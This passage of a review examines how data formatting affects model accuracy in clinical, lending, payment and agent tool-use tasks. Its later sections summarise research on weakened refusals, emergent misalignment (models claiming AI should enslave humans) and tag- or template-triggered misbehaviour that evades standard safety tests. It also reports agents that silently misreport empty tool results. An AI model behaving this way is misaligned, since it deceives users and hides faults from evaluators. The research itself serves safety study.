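The 70B model's low score on the timeline is also misleading. Most of the names marked wrong were correct drugs with a catalogue number attached, such as "lisinopril 10 MG Oral Tablet (RxNorm: 314076)". The timeline prints this number straight after the name, and the model copied both. Exact matching counted each such answer as one invented drug and one missing drug, although a pharmacist would have accepted it. Pator instead suggests that the model had trouble reasoning about time.

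### Sorting the drugs before the model sees them

The narrative differs from the other formats in its wording and also in putting the active drugs first. To do that, a program has to check the status of every prescription, which is the task that Pator set the models. A hospital with such a program could print the list and wouldn't need a language model for this step.

Comparing the narrative with the Markdown table partly explains the improvement over JSON, because the table is in date order and has no headings for active and past drugs. For Mistral-7B, switching from JSON to the table gained 15 points, so most of the narrative's 19-point improvement didn't depend on sentences, sorting or headings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table gained less than 1 of the narrative's 3 points, so most of the improvement came from something specific to the narrative. Testing the same sentences in date order, and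 the same table with the active drugs at the top, would show what that was.

JSON takes so much space that Pator limited it to 100 entries per patient, keeping all the active drugs and the most recent past ones, while the other formats contained the full history. Even then, 13 patients' JSON prompts were longer than the 32,000 tokens that Mistral-7B was built to handle. Those patients would account for at most 6.5 points of the 19-point gap, even if Mistral had scored zero on all 13 with JSON and perfectly with the narrative. The rest must have another cause, perhaps the deep nesting or the amount of text around each drug name.

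### Missing drugs and invented drugs

The models generally left out active drugs more often than they added wrong ones. Average precision was higher than average recall in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and format, not all 20 as Pator reports. BioMistral scored zero on both measures in all four formats, and Llama-3.3-70B's two scores were equal with the narrative format. With JSON, Mistral-7B had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.67. It left out hydrochlorothiazide, a common drug for high blood pressure, for 34 of the 53 patients who were taking it.

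Wrong additions were even rarer than the averages suggest. The scoring program could not parse 33 of Phi's 200 replies with JSON and gave them zero precision, even though it extracted no drugs from them. Excluding those replies raises Phi's average precision from 0.73 to about 0.87. Pator's estimate that about 27% of the drugs Phi listed were wrong is based on the lower figure, so it is too high.

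The smaller models' recall also fell sharply as the number of drugs rose. Mistral-7B's recall was 0.96 for patients with one active drug and 0.24 for those with 11, while Llama-3.3-70B's stayed near-perfect up to 16. The number of years in the history made no visible difference. Staff who check a small model's list should therefore look mainly for missing drugs, especially in patients who take many.

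These errors are reading failures, since nothing in the experiment linked a format to a particular answer.

### Vital signs in the style of doctors' notes

Real notes are less tidy than any of Pator's formats. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) used real measurements from 200 patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database, in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* Each patient had 1 to 50 sets of vital signs. They wrote each patient's measurements as JSON-like entries, as sentences from one fixed template, and in the style of clinical notes. For the clinical-note version, they extracted the passages with vital signs from about 2,300 published patient descriptions and replaced the numbers with those from MIMIC-IV.

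They then asked 17 models to find a value, do a calculation, compare measurements over time (for instance, when a patient's heart rate first fell below a threshold) or count the records that met a condition. GPT-5, one of the strongest models in the study, had these accuracies, in %:

| Task | JSON-like | Fixed sentences | Note style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Calculate | 97.3 | 98.0 | 93.5 |
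| Compare | 86.7 | 84.8 | 72.2 |
| Count | 78.6 | 79.6 | 62.2 |

Turning the entries into regular sentences made almost no difference, but with the note style GPT-5 scored 14 points lower on comparisons and 16 lower on counting. Smaller models sometimes failed even to find a value. UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, lost 23 points on that task while the original Llama lost 6, so medical training doesn't guarantee that a model can handle medical notes.

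To find the cause, Nguyen and colleagues changed individual features of the fixed sentences, which is more informative than comparing whole formats. Missing units and abbreviations such as "HR" for heart rate caused most of the drop in performance on counting questions, and the two together caused a larger drop than either alone. Changing the order of the measurements or the punctuation between them had a negligible effect. But removing a unit also removes information, so part of the drop isn't purely due to format.

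The note-style scores are harder to interpret because the texts were about twice as long as the JSON-like ones and some contained mistakes. A manual check of 100 samples found mistakes in 4. That error rate could explain most of the 1-to-5-point drop the strongest models showed when finding a single value. It could matter more for counting, which goes through every record. If each sample was a single record, a patient with 20 records would have a 56% chance (1 − 0.96²⁰) of at least one faulty record, though not every fault would change the answer.

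### Predictions from whole charts

*Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, a later study led by *TabLLM*'s first author, tested predictions from much longer records. The language model Qwen3-Embedding-8B turned the charts of 6,739 Stanford patients into lists of numbers, and a logistic regression used these for 15 prediction tasks, such as predicting readmission within 30 days.

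A plain list of medical events gave an average AUC of 0.769. JSON gave 0.764, Markdown 0.763, YAML (which marks structure by indentation) 0.761 and XML 0.759. These differences are well within the margin of error, about 0.025 on each figure. The content mattered more than the format. To save space, the list included only the most recent entry for each medical code, and using the first entry instead lowered the AUC to 0.721.

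The four structured formats did better than the list at predicting laboratory results (0.858 to 0.863 against 0.842) but worse at predicting chest X-ray findings (0.676 to 0.694 against 0.722), a split that the averages hide. The cause may again be differences in content. The structured versions gave the last three values of common measurements and marked them as low, normal or high, which the plain list didn't do. Wordier formats also fit less of the chart within the 8,192-token limit.

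Format had larger effects when language models made the predictions themselves, without training on the task. In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) gave four models intensive-care records in five formats and averaged the results over seven outcomes. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with comma-separated rows. Gemini-2-Flash did best with a narrative, which raised its AUC by 0.051 over comma-separated rows. Qwen3-235B did best with JSON, by up to 0.064 over the rows, depending on the measure. Like Pator, Wang and colleagues suggest that narratives suit smaller models, but their smallest model, Qwen3-8B, did well with both JSON and the narrative. A hospital would do better to test formats on its own model than to choose one by model size.

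None of these comparisons tests what happens when a hospital changes its software after a model has been trained. Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) come closer in *PORTER*. They trained a model on records from a children's hospital in Toronto, using standard names for diagnoses, tests and drugs. They then described the same patients' events in the hospital's own terms, without retraining the transformer that reads the patient histories. The model's average AUC was 97.1% of the average for a model trained on the hospital's terms.

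The loss is somewhat larger than it sounds, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. If the comparison model scored 0.85, for example, PORTER would score 0.825 and lose about 7% of the advantage over guessing. Unlike an ordinary language model, PORTER also encodes each event's name separately and feeds numbers in through a different channel, so its stability is little evidence of how stable a model that takes in the whole chart as one text would be.

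### Loan applications

A lender has an extra reason to care about format, because a change that improves average accuracy can still make decisions less fair. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, tested ten open models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States, with between 614 and 1,451 applications per country. They compared JSON, a bulleted list, HTML, LaTeX and three styles of sentence. For a 32-year-old woman who wants to borrow for her education, the three styles begin like this:

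- Text: "The age is 32. The sex is female."
- GReaT: "age is 32, sex is female"
- LIFT: "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan"

The main performance measure was weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each outcome in proportion to how common the outcome is. No format was best on every dataset. On the Ghanaian data, the best results came from GReaT with Gemma-2-9B and from LIFT with Llama-3-70B. On the German data, the list and Text formats worked best, with two models fine-tuned for finance. On the American data, Gemma-2-27B was the best model in every format except LIFT.

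Most of the models weren't good enough to use. With JSON and no solved examples, none of them beat a simple logistic regression, and most did no better than giving every applicant the same answer. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised F1 by 4.9% to 59.6%, and with the examples included, the average differences between formats were modest.

Azime and colleagues measured fairness between men and women in two ways. Statistical parity compares the approval rates of all men and all women. Equality of opportunity compares them only among applicants who deserve a loan according to the data. Writing Ŷ = 1 for an approval and Y = 1 for a deserving applicant, the second gap is

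$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, \text{man}) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, \text{woman}).$$

A gap of 0.10 means that deserving men have a 10-point higher approval rate than deserving women. With JSON and no examples, the gaps included these:

| Model | Germany | Ghana | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMA-7B-full (finance) | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-27B, instruction-tuned | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
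| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Random guessing | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.35 |

The paper reports that GReaT and LIFT tended to raise F1 but widened the gaps between men and women. Instruction-tuned Gemma became fairer on the American data in some formats and less fair in others. With eight examples in the prompt, the gap on the Ghanaian data exceeded 0.10 in some formats. The paper gives exact gaps only for JSON and shows the other formats in charts.

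Random guessing, shown in the last row of the table, can't favour men, yet its gap was larger than any language model's in two countries. Each test set contained only about 120 to 290 applicants, so chance can produce sizeable gaps, although 0.38 is surprisingly large even for samples this small. Without margins of error, it's unclear how many of the differences between formats are real. A model that gives everyone the same answer also has no gap, so the zeros don't necessarily show that a model is fair.

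The Ghanaian figures are also flawed because the prompt asked whether the applicant was likely to repay, while the dataset records whether the bank granted the requested amount. The "deserving" applicants are therefore those a bank had approved, and the data come from a study of discrimination against women by Ghanaian banks. A model could have a gap of zero on this measure and still repeat the banks' past bias.

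### How a layout becomes a question of discrimination

Suppose a lender tests a model on loan applications from 100 men and 100 women who would all repay, formatting the applications first as JSON and then as sentences. The model approves 80 men and 80 women with JSON, and 90 men and 76 women with sentences. Switching to sentences raises correct approvals from 160 to 166, but four fewer women get a loan, and their approval rate falls 14 percentage points below men's. An engineer who chose the layout by accuracy alone would pick sentences without knowing that this puts women at a disadvantage.

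Format can also affect groups unequally even when the record doesn't mention sex. If older customers apply on paper and younger ones through an app, and the two systems export different templates, any sensitivity the model has to the template will affect the age groups differently. Azime and colleagues gave every applicant in a given run the same format, so they didn't test this.

Their experiments don't explain why LIFT and GReaT would widen the gaps. LIFT puts the applicant's sex in the subject of the sentence, which might draw more attention to it, but that is a guess. LIFT also corrected misspelt field names, so its results may partly reflect clearer content. An analysis of which words influenced the models was inconclusive overall, though in the American data it pointed to the loan's ID number, which should have no bearing on repayment.

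### Payments

The loan datasets are tiny compared with a payment company's. *VRLLM* (Dou, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Visa fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on billions of payment records. Each record has hundreds of fields and takes up 600 to 1,300 tokens as text. The model, also called VRLLM, estimates the probability that a transaction belongs to a rare class that Visa doesn't disclose.

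On stored transactions from a later period than the training data, VRLLM caught 38.3% of the rare cases at Visa's chosen false-alarm rate, compared with 37.5% for the model Visa already uses in production. Averaging the two models' scores raised the figure to 45.9%. The best of the other methods trained on the same data caught 11.8%. The whole comparison took place offline, and VRLLM is not in production.

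Dou and colleagues wrote the records in three templates. One contained only the values, one added short field names, and one described each field at greater length. All three had the same values in the same fixed order. After training on 1 million transactions, validation results were:

| Template | Cases caught (%) | Area under precision–recall curve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | 31.9 | 22.0 |
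| Short names and values | 33.3 | 22.6 |
| Long descriptions and values | 35.9 | 22.5 |

The long template caught 4 points more cases than the template with only values, which is five times VRLLM's lead over the existing model. But the second measure, which summarises performance over all thresholds, barely changed. In a larger experiment with up to 160 million transactions, short names helped at some intermediate stages, but the template with only values did better by the end. With enough examples, the model could apparently learn what each position meant. Each result came from a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

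Dou and colleagues trained and tested a separate model for each template. They don't report a test in which the template or field order changed after training, or say how much such a change would reduce performance. They suggest that field names would still be necessary if the order varied, and they describe a fixed input format and fixed software and hardware settings as critical for stable predictions.

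The values-only template would be especially fragile. If new software inserts a patient's weight before the blood pressure in the record "71, female, 152, 1.40", every later value moves one place, and nothing in the text shows that the third value is now a weight. Errors after such a change wouldn't count as format sensitivity, because the text no longer identifies the fields. A record with named fields still contains the same information after its fields are shuffled. Visa could shuffle the fields of stored transactions in the short template and count how many cross the alarm threshold.

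Using one template for everything keeps headings and punctuation constant, so they can't become a shortcut. But the length of the long template still varies with the data, because it replaces certain groups of empty values with a brief statement that they are zero or null, and those gaps may be informative.

Another experiment suggests that VRLLM would use a template to make predictions if the template were correlated with the label. Dou and colleagues changed only the product code in stored transactions, from a code with a positive rate of 0.24% in the training data to one with a rate of 33%. The average predicted probability rose from 0.41 to 0.84 for positive transactions and from 0.04 to 0.24 for negative ones. They conclude that the model had largely memorised each code's past rate. A product code may be legitimate evidence, but a model could learn a template's past rate in the same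 way.

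## How does formatting steer agents that choose tools and read their output?

An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a database search or an email service. Suppose a clinic asks an agent to email a doctor a patient's latest creatinine result. The agent reads a list of tool descriptions, picks a laboratory database, fills in the patient's number, receives several dated results, finds the latest one and passes it to an email tool. It never sees the tools' code. The tool descriptions (called schemas), the agent's calls and the replies are all serialized records, usually in JSON, so formatting can affect every step.

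### Choosing a tool

Agents often have several tools that could do the same job, and the order in which the tools are listed can decide which one they call. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, a request and two tools with identical descriptions. Both models chose the first tool about 86% of the time, 72 percentage points more often than the second. Preferring an option because of its place in a list is called position bias.

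The direction of the bias can vary within a single model. In an exploratory experiment by Wang, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutrally described tools in only 21% of trials. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) found that the same model always called the first of two tools for placing an order when the tools differed only in a name or in the description. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, but GPT-5.4-nano's preference reversed within Wang's study. It strongly favoured the second slot when one description praised a tool whose capacity was too small for the task.

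Neither study explains where these biases come from. Search results usually put the best match first, so a model may have learned to treat the first position as evidence of quality, which would be a formatting shortcut. The bias could also be a by-product of how models process a prompt. Only an experiment that controlled the order of options during training could distinguish between the two explanations.

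Li and colleagues also compared the parts of a tool's description. Their tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. In a collection of 367,174 such tools, they found 169 records with the name "send_email" that used 78 different sets of parameters, the named inputs that a tool accepts. Two of these tools might look like this:

```
send_email(to, subject, body)
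send_email(recipient_id, subject, body)
```

They gave five models choices between tools that differed in one respect: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters. To separate the effect of that difference from position, they modelled the probability of choosing the tool in position i as

$$\Pr(Y = i) = \frac{\exp(\beta x_i + \gamma_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta x_j + \gamma_j)}.$$

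Here x<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the tool has the more common version of the feature (or, for descriptions, the more complete one) and 0 otherwise. β measures the effect of having that version on which tool the model chooses, and γ<sub>i</sub> measures the effect of the tool's position.

When three tools were available, parameters had the largest statistically reliable effect in 19 of 30 combinations of task and model. The median β was 3.82 for parameters, which multiplies the odds of a choice by about 46, and 1.48 for server names, which multiplies them by about 4. When there were two tools, position often outweighed everything except a strong preference about parameters.

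Some of these preferences are reasonable rather than evidence of a shortcut, because a field's name is part of its meaning. Renaming "to" as "recipient_id" cut a tool's share of choices between two tools to between 1% and 10%, whereas "receiver" left it at 35% to 51%. The models probably took "recipient_id" to mean an internal number, but the request contained an email address. The drop disappeared when the fields had identical descriptions, which supports this explanation.

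A field's name can lead a model to choose the wrong tool. When a request asked for a copy to a second person and only one tool had a "cc" field, all five models chose that tool every time. When the same tool also used "recipient_id", three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the rest, they called a tool that couldn't send the copy.

The preferences about structure are harder to explain by meaning. To file a bug report or task on a code-sharing site, the models chose tools with separate parameters over tools that put the parameters into one object in 93% to 100% of trials, though the object's name, "params_dict", may have been less informative. The wording of the request also mattered. Models generally preferred separate fields for a code repository's owner and name, but when the request joined the two with a slash, this preference weakened in all five models and reversed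 in Qwen3.7-Plus.

Layout can also change how much weight a model gives to advertising. Wang tested GPT-5.4-nano on tasks such as emailing 120 people, where one tool had enough capacity and the other didn't. Without advertising, the model chose the capable tool in 84% of trials when the tools' limits were in sentences and 88% when they were in labelled fields. Praise for the weaker tool lowered these rates to 49% and 75%. With that praise, GPT-5.4-mini did no better with fields than with sentences, so the benefit may not extend beyond the smallest models.

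*BiasBusters* (2025) provides the most direct evidence of a learned preference. It describes training Qwen3-8B further on text that repeatedly included one language-detection tool's description. The tool's share of selections among similar tools rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Repetition doesn't make a tool better, so the model had learned to favour the tool for an irrelevant reason. Because the training repeated the whole description, the experiment doesn't show that any formatting feature caused the change.

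### Filling in the arguments

Once an agent has the right tool, small changes to the schema matter much less. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote 31 alternative tool schemas for a simulated environment with thermostats, calendars and robot vacuums. They gave nine open models the same 2,748 requests under each schema, and a program translated the models' calls into calls to the original tools. Reordering the arguments, nesting them inside another object or removing the descriptions changed any model's success rate by at most 4 points.

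This is consistent with the strong preferences that Li and colleagues found. In most of their comparisons every tool could do the job, so even a mild preference could settle the choice. In the simulated environment, the model had to carry out a particular action and use that action's tool correctly. A vendor with an awkward schema could therefore lose most of its traffic even if agents would have no trouble using the tool.

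Reorganising the tools did more damage. Liu, Tan and colleagues merged all the functions of a domain into one tool with an "operation" argument, and laid out the other arguments in three ways. The flat layout labels each argument with its function, as in "set_thermostat::zone". The nested layout puts all the arguments into one shared object. The union layout gives each function its own object. The table shows how far success changed from its original level, in percentage points:

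| Model | Original success (%) | Flat | Nested | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76 | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79 | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77 | −70 | −73 | −74 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84 | −1 | −64 | −2 |

The nested layout lowered every model's success by 19 to 73 points, but part of this loss may come from missing information. In the study's example, the nested schema doesn't show which function an argument such as "heat_to" belongs to, while the other two layouts do. The schemas are equivalent for the program that executes the calls, but perhaps not for a model that has to work out what to write.

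Other failures look like habits from training. With the flat layout, Qwen3-30B-A3B tended to call functions by their own names, as if they were still separate tools. When Liu, Tan and colleagues accepted such calls if the intended action was right, the model's success rate rose by 69 points, recovering almost all of the loss. The model had mostly understood the requests but written the calls in a more familiar form.

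Training on one schema can strengthen a habit like this. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the original schema lowered its success by 26 points when tools were merged by class, but raised it by 11 points when each domain had a single merged tool. Reinforcement learning on the original schema caused no such losses, unlike in Aissi and colleagues' text games, where it left small models dependent on one wording. With both methods, the difficult schemas improved substantially only when training included them. As in those games, this is reliance on a template rather than a formatting shortcut.

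### Reading the reply

Replies from real tools can be far longer than the tables in most reading tests. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about JSON replies from services such as hotel booking and company filings. The average reply length ranged from 24,000 to 74,000 characters across services. GPT-4o was the most accurate model, at 77%, and most of the models did better overall when they wrote code to parse the reply.

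As replies grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy dropped by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral-Large. The longer replies also contained more records, so the drop reflects both content and length. Kate and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the replies at 80,000 tokens and moving the record with the answer. The models tended to do better when it came near the end. This position bias caused reading failures, with accuracy varying by 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral-Large depending on where the record appeared.

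Newer models have since replaced all 15, but length was still a problem in a more recent test. Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, studied an AI travel agent that Hoang's company runs. A model received the first rows of a stored list of flights and had to return only the afternoon departures. The question stayed the same as the number of rows increased. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned a correct table in 83% of runs with 5 rows and 6% with 100. When the rows came from the longest list, GPT-4o-mini broke down at fewer than 10 rows and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 10 to 25, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was still right half the time with all 198.

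These four models weren't the strongest available in late 2026, so the best ones can probably handle longer lists. The scoring was also strict, since one missing row made the whole table wrong. Because a longer list usually needs a longer answer, the test doesn't show whether the models failed to read the rows or to write them out.

### Notations shorter than JSON

Developers have tried to shorten schemas and replies with compact notations. *Notation Matters* compares JSON with two of these, TOON and TRON, in agent tasks. TOON replaces most brackets and quotation marks with indentation and comma-separated rows, and TRON defines a repeated structure once and then reuses it. When only the schemas and replies were in the new notation, TOON saved 2% to 18% of tokens and TRON saved up to 27%, depending on the model. Average accuracy fell by up to 9 points with TOON and changed by between −14 and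 +3 points with TRON.

Individual results changed more than the averages did. With TOON, Mistral-Small-24B fell from 89% to 53% on one set of function-calling tasks but gained 13 points on a different benchmark.

Models had more trouble when they also had to write their calls in the new notation. On tasks that required several calls at once, accuracy fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and notation, probably because the models had seen such calls mainly in JSON. In longer tasks, the model had to try again whenever the software couldn't parse a call. These retries could cancel out the token savings, and Qwen3-32B sometimes used 11% more tokens than with JSON. *HYVE* (2026), which describes a system for preparing machine data for language models, also keeps indented JSON as the default. TOON saved up to 31% of tokens there but could make structured output worse.

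Compact notation can also lose content. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, early versions of its compact formats left out or distorted parts of the tool definitions. The final Markdown version was about 18.5% shorter than JSON. The developers trained the models on nine combinations of formats for tool definitions and calls. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes similarly varying the text around tool replies to make the model more robust.

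McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, included TOON in the SQL comparison mentioned earlier, where format had no significant effect on overall accuracy. The models, among them Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, searched files that described the database before they wrote their queries. Average accuracy ranged from 72.3% with JSON and TOON to 75.4% with YAML. (The changes of −7.7% to +2.7% that *Notation Matters* attributes to format actually compare searching files with having the whole database description in the prompt.)

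In McMillan's tests, the gap between a model's best and worst format was 2 to 5 percentage points for the three strongest models and 10 to 20 for the five open ones. McMillan used 100 questions and ran each test once, so chance could explain many of these gaps. Chance is a less likely explanation for the largest gap, where Llama-4-Maverick scored 71% with Markdown and 51% with JSON.

The TOON files were about 25% smaller than the YAML files, but agents used 38% more tokens on average with TOON. Each search returned denser text, and some models wasted searches on patterns from more familiar formats. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches with TOON for a question that took 3 with YAML.

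Format also influenced how models interpreted ambiguous questions. "Customer state" could refer to a customer's home address or to the address on a transaction. With Markdown, 72% of models chose one of these interpretations, compared with 33% with YAML. Claude Opus 4.5 handled the ambiguity correctly in every format. Both addresses were available, so the layout seems to have affected which one models chose, not whether they could read the data. This tendency could reflect a learned shortcut, but McMillan didn't test where it came from.

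### Reporting what the tool returned

An agent can also introduce errors when it rewrites a tool's reply for the user. Hoang (2026), in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, asked a travel agent to present stored flight lists as a Markdown table, as JSON or through the model's built-in mode for structured output. In each format, 11% to 13% of the cells counted as corrupted. Times were wrong, names were shortened or rows were missing, and no error message appeared. The three formats did about equally well on average but failed in different ways on the longest lists.

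The percentage may overstate how many values are wrong, because Hoang's scoring gives zero to a table with the wrong number of rows, even if every value in it is correct.

Missing and extra rows were the main problem in Hoang's later study. In the experiments on table size, 96 of the 99 failed turns contained the wrong set of flights, though almost all the values were correct. Across 24 dialogues, the table was fully correct in 45.7% of turns when Gemini 2.5 Flash filtered and rewrote the lists itself, and in 92.3% when it only chose the filter settings and ordinary software selected and displayed the flights.

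Such mistakes can carry over into later answers. In one dialogue, the model showed only 55 of 74 flights. When the user then asked for the afternoon departures, the model worked from that incomplete list and returned 45 flights instead of 11. The model answered incorrectly 72% of the time after an incorrect answer, compared with 31% after a correct one. Part of this difference would appear even if errors didn't carry over, because a dialogue with long tables is difficult at every turn. But when Hoang traced individual values, up to 30% of the failures seemed to come from an earlier error.

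### From a misreading to an action

In the clinic example, an agent that overlooks the newest creatinine result will email an older one. Nothing stops it, because the email tool accepts old results as well as new ones. The agent is also unlikely to notice the mistake. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites a test by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

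Enforcing a valid format doesn't ensure that the content is correct. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, had four open models turn 300 restaurant requests into JSON orders. With an enforced schema, every order had the right form, but only 81% of GPT-OSS-120B's responses and 31% of Qwen3-30B's were fully correct. In 14% of cases, Qwen3-30B accepted an order that it should have refused or queried, such as cheese sauce for a customer who had asked for no dairy. Both models were about as accurate without the enforced schema, when they were simply asked for JSON in the prompt.

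Empty replies are particularly risky. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory agent that made up an equipment identifier, received no rows, and reported that the equipment's quality was excellent. In *SilentProbe*, Li (2026) tested how often live commercial services from 27 vendors can cause this kind of confusion. When a query broke a rule that the schema stated in machine-checkable form, the service returned an error in all 111 cases. When the rule appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 queries failed silently, with a reply that looked like a successful search.

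Agents noticed only 12% of the silent failures, and in 41% they wrongly told the user there was nothing to find. The tool's reply doesn't contain the information the agent needs, so this isn't a reading failure in the usual sense. A line missing from a patient's record can create the same problem.

### When a vendor changes a tool

A vendor's update can change what an agent's tool call does even if the call itself stays the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents create code repositories. If a call leaves out the privacy setting, version 1.3 creates a public repository and version 1.4 creates a private one. If an agent relies on the description from version 1.4 but a server still running version 1.3 handles the call, the call succeeds and code that should be private becomes public. Including the privacy setting in the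 call avoids the problem in both versions.

Comparing tool descriptions won't always reveal a change in a tool's behavior. One version of DBHub, a database tool, let a call alter data in read-only mode, while a later version with the same description rejected the call.

An update can also change the model's choices. If a vendor renames "to" as "recipient_id", the results from Li and colleagues suggest that many agents will switch to a competitor's email tool. If a laboratory database switches from listing results oldest first to newest first, an agent that reads the end of a reply more reliably than the beginning may miss the latest creatinine value. In both cases every call succeeds, so no errors are logged.

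## Can formatting change a model's conduct as well as its accuracy?

Formatting can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request, gives malicious advice or treats a prompt as a test. An early sign of this came from fine-tuning on material unrelated to safety.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even if the new examples are harmless. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that the size of the loss depends on the template. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on school mathematics problems and then gave it 400 harmful requests. Some templates included a safety prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and safe. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4 gave the worst possible harm rating:

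| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in the test | Before fine-tuning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2.8 | 11.0 |
| No | Yes | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Yes | No | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.0 | 18.1 |

The safety prompt worked perfectly on the original model and worst on the model that had been trained with it. Perhaps the prompt lost its link with refusing because the model had seen it beside so many examples of answering. Leaving the prompt out of training and adding it afterwards preserved nearly all the protection but lowered mathematics accuracy by about 3 points. Not every mismatch between the templates used during and after training helped. The sentence patterns in Shaib and colleagues' study could also weaken refusals, so the effect isn't limited to explicit safety prompts.

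### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers said AI should enslave humans. Neither the original GPT-4o nor a version trained on secure code gave such answers.

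Betley and colleagues found that asking for the answer in JSON or as a Python string significantly raised the rate of misaligned answers. The Python format even revealed misalignment in models that had seemed unaffected. In a second experiment, they trained models on number sequences in which numbers with bad associations, such as 666, came up often. Misalignment was strongest when the questions had the same structure as the training examples.

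### Harmful answers inside tags

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a formatting cue can confine the misbehaviour to certain prompts. Three open models trained only on harmful advice about medicine, sports or finance. Every training prompt ended with an instruction to reply within start and end tags, and every harmful answer stood between those tags. Saxena then asked the models general questions with and without the tag instruction. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

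| Model | Medicine, without → with | Sports, without → with | Finance, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0 → 22.8 | 2.5 → 25.0 | 16.3 → 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 → 13.0 | 1.3 → 8.8 | 13.8 → 21.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 → 12.2 | 2.5 → 26.3 | 6.3 → 32.5 |

After the medical training, an ordinary safety test would have found almost no misalignment. The separation was weaker for finance, which Saxena attributes to the overlap between financial ideas and general knowledge. The sports and finance figures are all multiples of 1/80, so each is probably based on about 80 answers. For Llama on finance, that would mean 11 misaligned answers versus 17, a difference that could be due to chance.

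Every training example was harmful and had the tags, so the result resembles the reliance on one wording in Aissi and colleagues' text games more than it resembles a formatting shortcut. Saxena also trained the models on a mixture in which harmful medical answers had tags and good ones didn't. In that mixture the tags predicted harm, as in a true shortcut, and the results were similar, at 0.2% to 0.5% without the instruction and 11.8% to 21.8% with it.

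Saxena argues that the models respond to the instruction's meaning and not its exact form, because two rephrased versions still gave rates of 11.2% and 10.0% in Qwen, against 21.8% for the original. This evidence is weak because both versions named the same two tags, so a model that reacted only to the tags would also have passed the test. A second experiment has the same problem, since its cue was a phrase about a duck and every variant kept the word "duck". If anything, the drop of about half in Qwen's rate suggests that the exact wording matters a good deal.

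### Models that pass the standard tests

Real training sets usually contain far more good examples than bad ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether the good examples remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When they asked for each answer as a Python string in a small template, the rates were 22% and 31% with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

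The template contained the line "COMPLETE CODE HERE", which also appears in prompts from the insecure-code dataset. The cue was therefore partly formatting repeated from the training data and partly a request for code-like output. The experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

Training on good examples after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 examples of helpful chat, the rate with the coding template was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three versions of the model, so 0.41% is about 10 answers out of 2,400. A test without the template would probably have missed the remaining problem.

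Subject matter can work as a cue in the same way. In another experiment, the training data were recipes, and only the fish recipes were poisonous. The models behaved normally on general questions but sometimes misbehaved when a question mentioned fishing or the sea. GPT-4o misbehaved in 8.7% of its answers to one such question. Some other cues were hard to foresee because they shared only a few words with the training prompt. A developer who doesn't know which examples were bad would be unlikely to guess what to test.

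### The same content in two formats

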